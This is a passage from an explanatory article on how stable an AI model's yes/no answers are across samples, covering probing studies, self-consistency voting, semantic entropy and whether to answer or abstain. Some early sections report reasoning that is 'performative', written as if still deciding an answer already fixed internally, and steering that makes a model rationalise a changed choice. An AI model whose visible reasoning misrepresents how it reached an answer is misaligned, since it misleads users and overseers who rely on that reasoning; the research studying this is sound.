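*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering worked better on reasoning models. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool, which is also a choice between two options. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe could predict the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both tests. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, one model normally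 explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

Even so, the probe made the same prediction before the reasoning as at the end in just over 80% of cases. In the rest, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on when reasoning matters. It studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions, and compared three predictions of the final answer at successive points in the reasoning. The first came from a probe. The second was the answer the model gave when forced to stop reasoning and answer at once. The third came from another language model, which read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

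On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate long before the reader was. DeepSeek-R1 wrote as if it were still working out an answer that the probe could already predict from its activations. The researchers call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together.

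To measure the contrast, they compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the visible reasoning and the internal signal developed at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so hard questions don't guarantee that a model reaches its answer entirely through its visible reasoning.

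Changes of mind in the text were more often genuine. On 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with at least 90% confidence throughout. In those answers the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation about 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. So when the assistant stops to reconsider whether a text message counts as writing, that is some evidence of real uncertainty, though the researchers could not reliably match individual passages to shifts in the probe's predictions.

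### What it costs to fix the answer first

Early commitment may do little harm if a model settles early only on questions it can answer without reasoning. Comparing early and late commitment fairly is difficult because most language models write from left to right, and moving the answer changes the text around it. Diffusion language models can avoid this problem because they start with blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. The answer can therefore become permanent before the reasoning that appears above it.

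Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, used this to isolate the effect of timing. They gave three such models 640 four-option arithmetic questions, each with one blank reserved for the answer, and kept the models from filling that blank until about halfway through. For comparison, they held back one blank in the reasoning that the model would otherwise have filled at almost the same time as the answer.

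| Model | Accuracy with a reasoning word delayed | Accuracy with the answer delayed | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 |

Both delays were equally long, so the gain must come from delaying the answer itself. The size of the gain is specific to this set-up, because a reserved blank made the models settle on their answers much earlier than they do in ordinary writing.

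Asking for reasoning also did not ensure that it came before the answer. On a standard set of arithmetic word problems, Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of its reasoning in 15.9% of responses, and in 24.5% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A model that writes from left to right can't literally do this, but it can do something similar if its activations favour one answer so strongly that the reasoning has no effect.

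### A readable answer is not yet a decision

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may predict a model's answer without detecting a decision, although probing studies tend to treat a predictable answer as one the model has already chosen. Reasoning usually mentions several candidate answers. Just before the model writes one, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce its name, and a probe may detect this whether or not the model will choose that candidate.

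Han and colleagues tested the idea on puzzles in which the model weighs several candidates. They selected answers that ended up correct but named a wrong candidate before the right one, and examined the token just before the first wrong candidate appeared. A probe reading Qwen3.5-4B's activations at that point identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A second probe of the same kind, trained on the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

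The same paper reports the opposite result for Qwen3-8B reasoning about multiple-choice knowledge questions. A probe that took in all the preceding text predicted the final answer far better than it predicted the option about to be mentioned, even before the reasoning had referred to any option by its letter. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result. But the knowledge questions came from the same family as Boppana and colleagues' recall questions, while the puzzles were hard to solve without reasoning. The objection therefore weakens the claim that models generally decide in advance, but leaves the evidence about recall questions mostly unaffected.

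*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes a decision that forms during the reasoning. An assistant follows a conversation among several people and has to choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe on its activations predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations held hardly any extra information about the choice. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

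Some of that rise may only mean that the probe could detect the conclusion in what the model had just written. Mendi and Bent therefore also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the choice. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many choices, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so the remaining half was evidently pulling the model towards its original choice. Mendi and Bent describe this influence as modest but reliable.

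They also trained a version of the same model to choose immediately. Its choice could be read from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. It judged when to speak better than the version that reasoned first, missing 8% of the moments that called for a contribution compared with 58%, and it interrupted wrongly only slightly more often (28% against 23%). Without this training or any reasoning, the model had chosen to speak almost all the time. Reasoning first therefore works well for a model that has not learned to make a particular decision in one step, but training can sometimes work better. However, the trained version gives no reasons for anyone to check.

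### Where a fresh sample has to start

To test whether the tenant's answer could go the other way, a developer has to regenerate the reply from before the word "Yes". If the developer saves money by keeping the start of the reply, including "Yes", and generating only the rest 20 times, all 20 continuations will normally argue for yes, even if the model had a 30% chance of starting with "No".

Keeping only some of the reasoning is less drastic but still misleading. Let q be the chance of a yes given the text that the developer has kept. It varies with the text, and its average over all the texts the model might have written is the yes-share, p. The average chance that two continuations of the same text contradict each other is

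2p(1−p) − 2Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q, a measure of how much it differs from one text to another. The first term is the flip rate from the earlier sections. The second can never be negative, so restarting partway through will on average understate the flip rate, and the more the early text influences the verdict, the worse the understatement.

Suppose the tenant's assistant says yes 95% of the time when it opens with the purpose of the notice requirement and 5% of the time when it opens with the meaning of "written", and that it uses the first opening often enough that 70% of its answers overall are yes. Two answers sampled from the question alone would contradict each other 42% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two answers that continue from the same opening.

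Mendi and Bent found that the probability of the verdict word at the end of the reply was close to 100% whether they left the model's reasoning in place, removed it or corrupted it, so that probability isn't a safe substitute for repeated sampling either. Each sample must therefore start from the question in a new conversation, and the assistant must regenerate any hidden reasoning too.

Even when samples start from the question, their agreement may have little to do with reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether somebody who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car must be there to be washed. Jo tested five versions of the instructions, each with reasoning switched on and off, and drew 20 samples for every combination. Between 85% and 100% of the samples recommended walking, and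 reasoning made little difference. One sample mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but still recommended walking.

Jo also found preliminary signs in the activations of an early lean toward walking. A tool that answers questions about activations in plain language gave "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six replies in the group that went on to recommend driving. The numbers are small, and the tool is sensitive to wording. In a check on replies that had just stated their recommendation, rewording the question raised its successes from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16. But the result is consistent with the recommendations themselves. Nine of the ten replies in the whole experiment that recommended driving came with reasoning switched on, so reasoning did occasionally overcome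 the lean.

Jo's samples were statistically independent, because each was a separate draw that started from the question. But nearly all of them began with the same first impression, so they were not independent examinations of the problem. Whether agreement is evidence that an answer is right depends partly on this difference.

The tenant's 14 to 6 split is similarly ambiguous. The model may have picked "Yes" or "No" at the start, with odds of 70 to 30, and then justified its pick, in which case the reasons in the 20 replies do not explain the split. Or it may have reasoned first and interpreted "written" differently in different replies, in which case the developer could compare them to find which point decides the answer. If all 20 replies had been yes, the developer could not tell from the count whether 20 lines of reasoning had converged or the model had started with a bias toward yes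 that its reasoning never changed.

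## Does agreement between samples show that an answer is right?

Agreement between samples makes an answer more likely to be right, but it is weak evidence. In tests on factual questions, agreement and similar measures of confidence usually rank a right answer above a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. They do much worse on mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. One of the main reasons to expect agreed answers to be right is that wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

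### Taking the most common answer

The best-known use of agreement is self-consistency, which means sampling several lines of reasoning and returning the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 replies to each question, and counted the final answers without regard to the reasoning behind them. Compared with a single greedy reply, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school arithmetic problems and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions.

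Wang and colleagues' explanation was that correct lines of reasoning tend to arrive at the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to. Suppose that 8 of 20 samples solve an arithmetic problem and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer. The right answer wins with 40% of the votes. On a yes/no question, the 12 mistaken samples would all give the same wrong answer and outvote the other 8. Voting can therefore produce the right arithmetic answer when most samples are wrong, but it can't do this for a yes/no answer. This fits the result for UL2-20B, the smallest model in the study, which was close to guessing on StrategyQA and gained almost nothing from 40 votes (53.3% to 54.9%).

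### Measuring agreement by meaning

Counting votes is harder when answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sampling ten answers, grouping those that share a meaning, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each logically implies the other, which a language model checks. The spread is the semantic entropy:

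SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest version of the method, P(c) is the share of samples in group c. The result is zero when all the samples mean the same thing, and it grows as their meanings vary more.

With only two possible verdicts, this reduces to a function of the yes-share:

SE = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

Semantic entropy for the tenant example is 0.61, not far below the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. It falls whenever stability rises, so on yes/no questions the two measures rank answers identically, and a developer who computes it learns nothing beyond the count of 14 to 6. The developer must also group replies by their verdicts alone. Two replies that both say yes for different reasons don't imply each other, so grouping whole replies would count them as a disagreement.

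The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model names the right target of the drug sotorasib on some runs and a similar but wrong one on others. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned a misconception in training.

### When voting helps on a yes/no question

The case for voting is easiest to see if the yes-share is perfectly calibrated, so that yes is the right answer to 70% of the questions with a yes-share of 70%. A single sample can be right in two ways. It can say yes when yes is right, with probability p × p, or no when no is right, with probability (1−p) × (1−p). Its chance of being right is therefore

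p² + (1−p)²

The majority answer is right with probability max(p, 1−p). For the tenant, that is 70%, compared with 58% for a single sample.

| Stability | One sample is right | Majority answer is right | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 8 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 12 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 4.5 |

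The gain from voting peaks at 12.5 points when stability is 75%. Voting adds nothing when the samples split evenly, because there is no majority, and little when they are nearly unanimous, because a single sample would usually have given the majority answer. These figures assume enough samples to identify the true majority.

Real models need not be calibrated, so it helps to drop that assumption. Let s be the stability and m the chance that the majority answer is right. A single sample is right with probability ms + (1−m)(1−s), and a vote is right with probability m. The difference is

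gain from voting = (1−s)(2m−1)

Voting improves accuracy only if the majority answer is right on more than half of the questions. Suppose a developer collects 100 yes/no lease questions on which the model splits 14 to 6 across 20 samples. If the majority answer is right on 70 of them, voting raises the expected number of correct answers from 58, with one sample per question, to 70. If the model has misunderstood something about leases and the majority answer is right on only 40, voting lowers the number from 46 to 40. The split is 14 to 6 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the samples whether voting helps.

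*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Agreement among a few samples did not reliably show which problems voting would help with.

### More votes from the same model

Taking the majority of a thousand samples would give the right answer on about 70 of the 100 lease questions in the calibrated example. Each sample has a 70% chance of being right on 70 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 30, so the majority is almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second. Each sample is right 58% of the time on average, and the classical theory of juries implies that the majority of a thousand such samples should almost always be right. That theory assumes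 that jurors make their mistakes independently, but these samples tend to be wrong on the same questions.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared cause has pushed the voters below 50% accuracy. If shared causes never push them that low, the vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly. Voting is therefore limited by how often the model leans toward the wrong answer, and correlation alone does not make it fail.

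Correlation also reduces what repeated samples reveal about a model's accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a formula from survey research, where several people from one household are less informative than the same number of strangers. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples on the same question, n samples are worth only

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. In the calibrated lease example, ρ works out at about 0.14. Twenty samples per question are then worth about 5.5 independent ones for estimating the model's accuracy on such questions, and no number of samples is worth more than about 7. New questions would tell the developer more than further samples of the old ones. Bay and Yearick keep this separate from the choice of an answer, where extra samples only make it more certain that the model's favourite answer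 will win, whether or not it is right.

All the samples come from the same model, so they share any misconceptions it picked up in training. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude made the same prediction in all five runs for at least 99.3% of the people. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to its error rate for the group it predicted worst.

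### How well agreement separates right from wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well various confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and reports AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across Farquhar and colleagues' 30 combinations of model and task. The best AUROC for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. At an AUROC of 0.79, if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one would get the higher confidence score about one time in five, so a rule that withholds low-confidence answers will also withhold some correct ones.

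Agreement may be less informative when there are few possible answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, at 50 samples per question. Ding measured how well agreement predicted a correct majority answer, using a rank correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. The tests also differ in subject, so the number of options may not explain the gap, but the results suggest that agreement could be an even weaker sign of correctness on yes/no questions.

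GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model in Ding's data, but its agreement was the weakest evidence that an answer was right. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the results, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the data can't confirm this. An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

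Some agreement also comes from habits unrelated to the question. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some samples had agreed on an option's position in the list rather than its content. On a yes/no question, the equivalent is a habit of saying yes, such as GPT-5 mini's tendency to call research hypotheses true.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

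A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives on nearly every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent only if all 15 samples matched the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes, and a check based on disagreement would catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

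Tan and colleagues then compared four methods of detecting errors, using four models on both sets of questions. The table gives each method's lowest and highest AUROC.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
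| A probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from being one of the best signals to the worst. Most of its scores on consistent errors are below 0.5, so it tended to rank wrong answers as more certain than right ones. This happens because consistent errors, by definition, show no disagreement between samples, while some correct answers do. The trained probe's scores fell less because it uses the model's activations and doesn't depend on the samples differing.

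Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers rarer but more likely to agree with each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per problem from five sets of problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on the main set of mathematics problems, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

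Althoubi's result can't transfer directly to yes/no questions, where all wrong answers are the same. For those, the important question is whether reasoning moves the majority to the right answer. It usually did in these tests, but not in the car-wash experiment described earlier.

Asking a second model may expose errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues also detected consistent errors better when they added a probe on another model's activations. Yet *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

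The 9.6% is how often a second, larger model shares a mistake, while the 87% is how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong option. On a yes/no question the 87% would become 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. So a second opinion on the tenant's lease is useful only if the other model is often right where the first is wrong, and nobody has measured this for lease questions.

Samples can also agree on an answer to an unanswerable question. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took exam questions with pictures and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by cropping out the relevant part or rewriting the question. They drew ten samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it abstain whenever no answer won a majority. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than abstaining at random, this majority rule scored −0.109,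 and it abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions. On questions about long documents, it scored 0.083. Prompting the model to consider whether it had enough evidence before answering did better, scoring 0.334 on the exam questions and 0.284 on the document questions.

On a yes/no question, the same majority rule would abstain only when ten samples split five to five. More generally, samples share any gaps in their input. If the tenant pastes one clause and omits a definition of "writing" from another page, all 20 samples may rely on the same assumption about what the word means.

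### Ranking, withholding and correcting

A confidence score can rank answers well without helping the person who asked. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three uses of such a score. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. It can help an assistant withhold doubtful answers, which makes the remaining answers more accurate but doesn't increase the number of correct ones. Or it can trigger a replacement answer, which improves overall accuracy only if the replacements fix more mistakes than they introduce.

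Sethi's clearest example used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 30 household tasks in a text-based simulation. One check compared each proposed action with the model's responses to three reworded prompts, and replaced the action if fewer than half matched. The agreement score ranked successful runs above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.990, but the model completed the same 11 tasks with or without the check. In a repeat with three runs per task, the check again changed no outcome and used 4.3 times as many calls to the model.

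This doesn't show that replacing answers never works. In a later test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 60 arithmetic problems, Sethi found that the checks never replaced an answer. A separate set of 60 answers contained four mistakes, but a statistically significant improvement would have needed six corrections, so even a perfect method could not have produced one.

Yes/no questions appear to offer an easy way to correct an answer, since the alternative to a wrong yes is always no. If e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, reversing all of them changes overall accuracy by

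(share of answers flagged) × (2e − 1)

which is an improvement only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. Majority voting fits this formula. It reverses a sample only when that sample is in the minority, which happens with probability 1−s, and the minority answer is wrong with probability m. That gives the same gain as before, (1−s)(2m−1).

Low stability alone is not a reason to reverse the majority answer. If the model is calibrated and its stability is 60%, the majority answer is wrong only 40% of the time, so reversing it would introduce more errors than it corrected. Disagreement between samples can still be a reason for an assistant to withhold or qualify the majority answer.

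### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to estimate a model's confidence from a single reply. They could use the probability the model assigned to its answer, or ask the model how confident it is.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they rated their confidence, so Kumaran could test whether the ratings better predicted correct answers or the later choice.

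For four models without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. For confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.65. Across all eight models in the study, four of which reasoned first, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. When Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance on correctness. So if a model tells the tenant it is "90% confident", that is better evidence of whether it would stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

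Token probabilities lose their advantage in models that reason before answering. They did worse than stated confidence in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons, probably because most of the uncertainty lies in the reasoning rather than the final word. For one of Althoubi's models, a high answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with reasoning on. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, and none beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

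Answer probabilities are most trustworthy when the model judges something simple and answers at once. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models two-choice questions about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. Among equally difficult images, a model was more likely to be right when the logits of the two answers were further apart. On complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correct answers, but it no longer behaved in every respect like a measure of the evidence. The tenant's question is closer to the complex case because it needs several steps of interpretation.

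None of these signals clearly predicts correctness better than agreement does. On 50 GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the model's estimate that its answer was true, all with wide margins of error. Agreement is also practical to use because it doesn't require access to token probabilities, and it directly measures whether the tenant would have received the opposite answer on another try.

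### What a split verdict establishes

If a yes/no question has a right answer and samples disagree, some of them must be wrong. A model that answers yes 70% of the time has an error rate of 30% on that question if the right answer is yes, and 70% if it is no.

Neither the split nor semantic entropy shows why the verdict is unsettled. The model may lack a legal fact, the tenant may have left out part of the lease, or courts may disagree about whether a text message is written notice. Better information would resolve only the first two problems.

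Unanimous samples don't show that an answer is right. If all 20 answers are yes, the model's error rate on the question is probably close to either zero or 100%, and more samples would only confirm that it keeps answering yes. To find out which, someone has to check the answer against a source outside the model, such as the rest of the lease or a court ruling on notice by text message.

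## What are the arguments for and against giving an answer that might have gone the other way?

The best argument for answering is that a guess from a good model usually helps, unless a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good. The best argument for withholding is that nobody should get a serious verdict by luck when the next person with the same case may get the opposite. A compromise is to tell the user which way the model leans and how strongly. This keeps most of the value of the guess without presenting it as settled, but it requires the assistant to find out how divided its answers are and the user to take that uncertainty into account.

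### When a guess is worth giving

Score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so that L is the harm of a mistake compared with the benefit of a right answer. If c is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1−c)L

which beats the zero for abstaining whenever

c > L/(1+L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
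|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The likelier answer to a yes/no question always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so if L is 1 or less, abstaining never scores better than giving that answer, however divided the model is. When a question has many possible answers, such as one asking for a date, the model's best guess might have only a 10% chance of being right, and abstaining would then score better even if L were 0.25.

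Suppose the tenant's yes-share of 70% is also the chance that yes is right. If L is 1, answering has an expected score of +0.4, so the assistant should answer. If L is 3, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. In practice the choice is less clear, because 14 yeses in 20 samples are compatible with a true yes-share above or below 75%, the break-even point when L is 3.

Scoring abstention at zero is also an assumption. A tenant who gets no verdict may phone a free advice line and lose nothing, or may have nobody to ask and miss the deadline for a claim. If the score for abstaining is a, answering has the higher expected score when c exceeds (L+a)/(1+L). With L at 3 and a at −0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%, and the assistant should answer the tenant after all. The case for answering is therefore strongest for people who have no one else to ask.

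### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, a mistaken yes and a mistaken no have cost the same, which is rarely true. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a standard rule for choosing between two options with unequal costs. If a false positive costs C₀₁ and a false negative costs C₁₀, the positive answer is worth giving only when its probability is at least

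C₀₁/(C₀₁ + C₁₀)

Suppose a parent asks whether a wild berry is safe for a child to eat. If a false "safe" is 20 times as bad as a false "unsafe", the assistant should say "safe" only when the probability that the berry is safe is above 20/21, or about 95%. Whether the model puts that probability at 60%, 70% or 90%, it should advise against eating the berry. An assistant can therefore give consistent advice even when it is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to the medical emergency that GPT-5 recognised in only seven or eight runs out of ten. If missing an emergency is far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, a 70% chance of one is more than enough reason to recommend emergency care every time.

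An assistant can be cautious in this way and still be honest if it words its answer as advice. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the berry is safe, it can honestly say "Don't eat it, because it might be poisonous." Saying "No, it's poisonous" would misstate its belief.

The tenant may be better off acting against the more likely answer. Suppose the deposit is $1,500 and losing a claim would cost $150. A mistaken yes would cost the tenant ten times as much as a mistaken no, so the assistant should advise dropping the claim only if the chance that the landlord is right exceeds 1,500/1,650, or about 91%. At 70%, the landlord can probably keep the money, but the tenant should still claim it, because a 30% chance of recovering $1,500 is worth $450 on average, while a 70% chance of losing $150 costs $105 on average.

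The assistant usually doesn't know how much money is at stake or what a claim would cost, but the tenant does or can find out. If the assistant gives a probability along with its answer, the tenant can work out whether a claim is worth making. This is a strong argument against both a bare "yes" and a refusal.

### Opposite verdicts for identical cases

Expected scores don't measure how mistakes are distributed among the people who bear them. If two tenants in the same building ask about the same clause and have a 42% chance of getting opposite answers, one may recover a deposit while the other gives up, and nothing about their cases would explain the difference. Many people object to this even when the advice is good on average.

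Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle two parents' dispute over who would get the preferred share of a holiday period with their children. Shull first argued that neither parent had objected, but later admitted that the toss was wrong. The state's supreme court removed him from office. Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, gave the court's reasons: deciding by coin toss disregards the evidence and the law, makes it harder for the parties to accept the result, and damages public confidence in the courts.

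Shull was also removed for his conduct in a different case. He had made an improper phone call and had twice made a woman lower her trousers in court to show a wound, which the court considered even worse than the coin toss.

The comparison is also unfair to the assistant in some ways. An assistant can't impose its verdict on anyone, and its 14 to 6 split comes from reading the clause, which a coin toss would ignore. But the parents knew that Shull was tossing a coin, whereas the tenant sees two paragraphs of legal reasoning and has no reason to suspect that chance played any part.

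Cooper and colleagues studied a closer parallel, predictions of who will commit another crime, which courts can use when they decide on bail. They trained 101 models of one type on COMPAS, a dataset of people in the US criminal justice system. Each model was trained on a different random selection from the same training data, and all of them classified the same people. For each person, the researchers estimated the chance that two of the models would agree, which is one minus the flip rate. For nearly a quarter of the people, this was close to 50%, the lowest value it can take with two options. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, a dissertation that includes this research, Cooper (2024) puts the share at about 20% and compares those predictions to coin flips.

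Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should abstain when its models disagree too often. Their experiments required a 75% chance that two models would agree, which means a stability of about 85% on a two-option question. The tenant's answer, with a 58% chance of agreement, and almost half of the COMPAS cases would fail this test.

Abstaining did remove many mistakes. On a set of census records used to predict income, a single model was wrong about 17% of the time. When the system abstained on cases with low agreement, the error rate was about 8% on the cases it answered and would have been close to 40% on those it withheld. However, it withheld more predictions about men than about women, so abstaining can also create inequality. Cooper and colleagues argue that this may still be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions, since the withheld cases can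 be decided without machine learning. The tenant may have no such alternative, though.

### Making the answer repeatable

A developer could address the objection that identical cases get different verdicts by fixing the random seed, on systems where that makes the output repeatable, or by taking a majority vote over several answers. Every tenant who asked about the same clause in the same words would then get the same answer.

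COMPAS illustrates why this doesn't fully answer the objection. Each of the 101 models would classify the same person the same way every time, but the prediction was still arbitrary because training on a slightly different selection of data could have reversed it. Fixing a seed similarly moves the element of chance from each tenant's conversation to the developer's choice of seed. With a different seed, every tenant might have received a no, and if the verdict is wrong, it's wrong for all of them.

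A majority vote arguably represents the model's view better, because it doesn't depend on a single draw. But it gives the same verdict whether the lead is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Cooper and colleagues tested a version of their system that took majority votes among groups of models before checking whether the groups agreed. This version withheld fewer income predictions, but about 14% of those it gave were wrong, compared with 8% without the extra votes.

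Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results also show that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 was far more consistent than GPT-4o, but its answers matched the court's decision 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o's 53.9%, both barely better than chance. Gemini 1.5's answers matched only 46.4% of the time. A court's decision is, however, an imperfect standard of accuracy in split cases.

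The objection that such an answer is arbitrary combines two complaints. The first is that the assistant treats similar cases differently, which a developer can fix by making its answers repeatable. The second is that the assistant's grounds are too weak to justify a flat yes or no, and making the answers repeatable would hide the variation without strengthening those grounds.

### Saying which way the model leans

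Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it shouldn't state one decisively and leave out the other. They want its wording to be as decisive as its samples are consistent, a property now known as faithful uncertainty. For a reply that makes a single claim, they measure it as

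faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based only on the reply's wording. Confidence is the share of fresh samples that don't contradict the claim. Both run from 0 to 1, so hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

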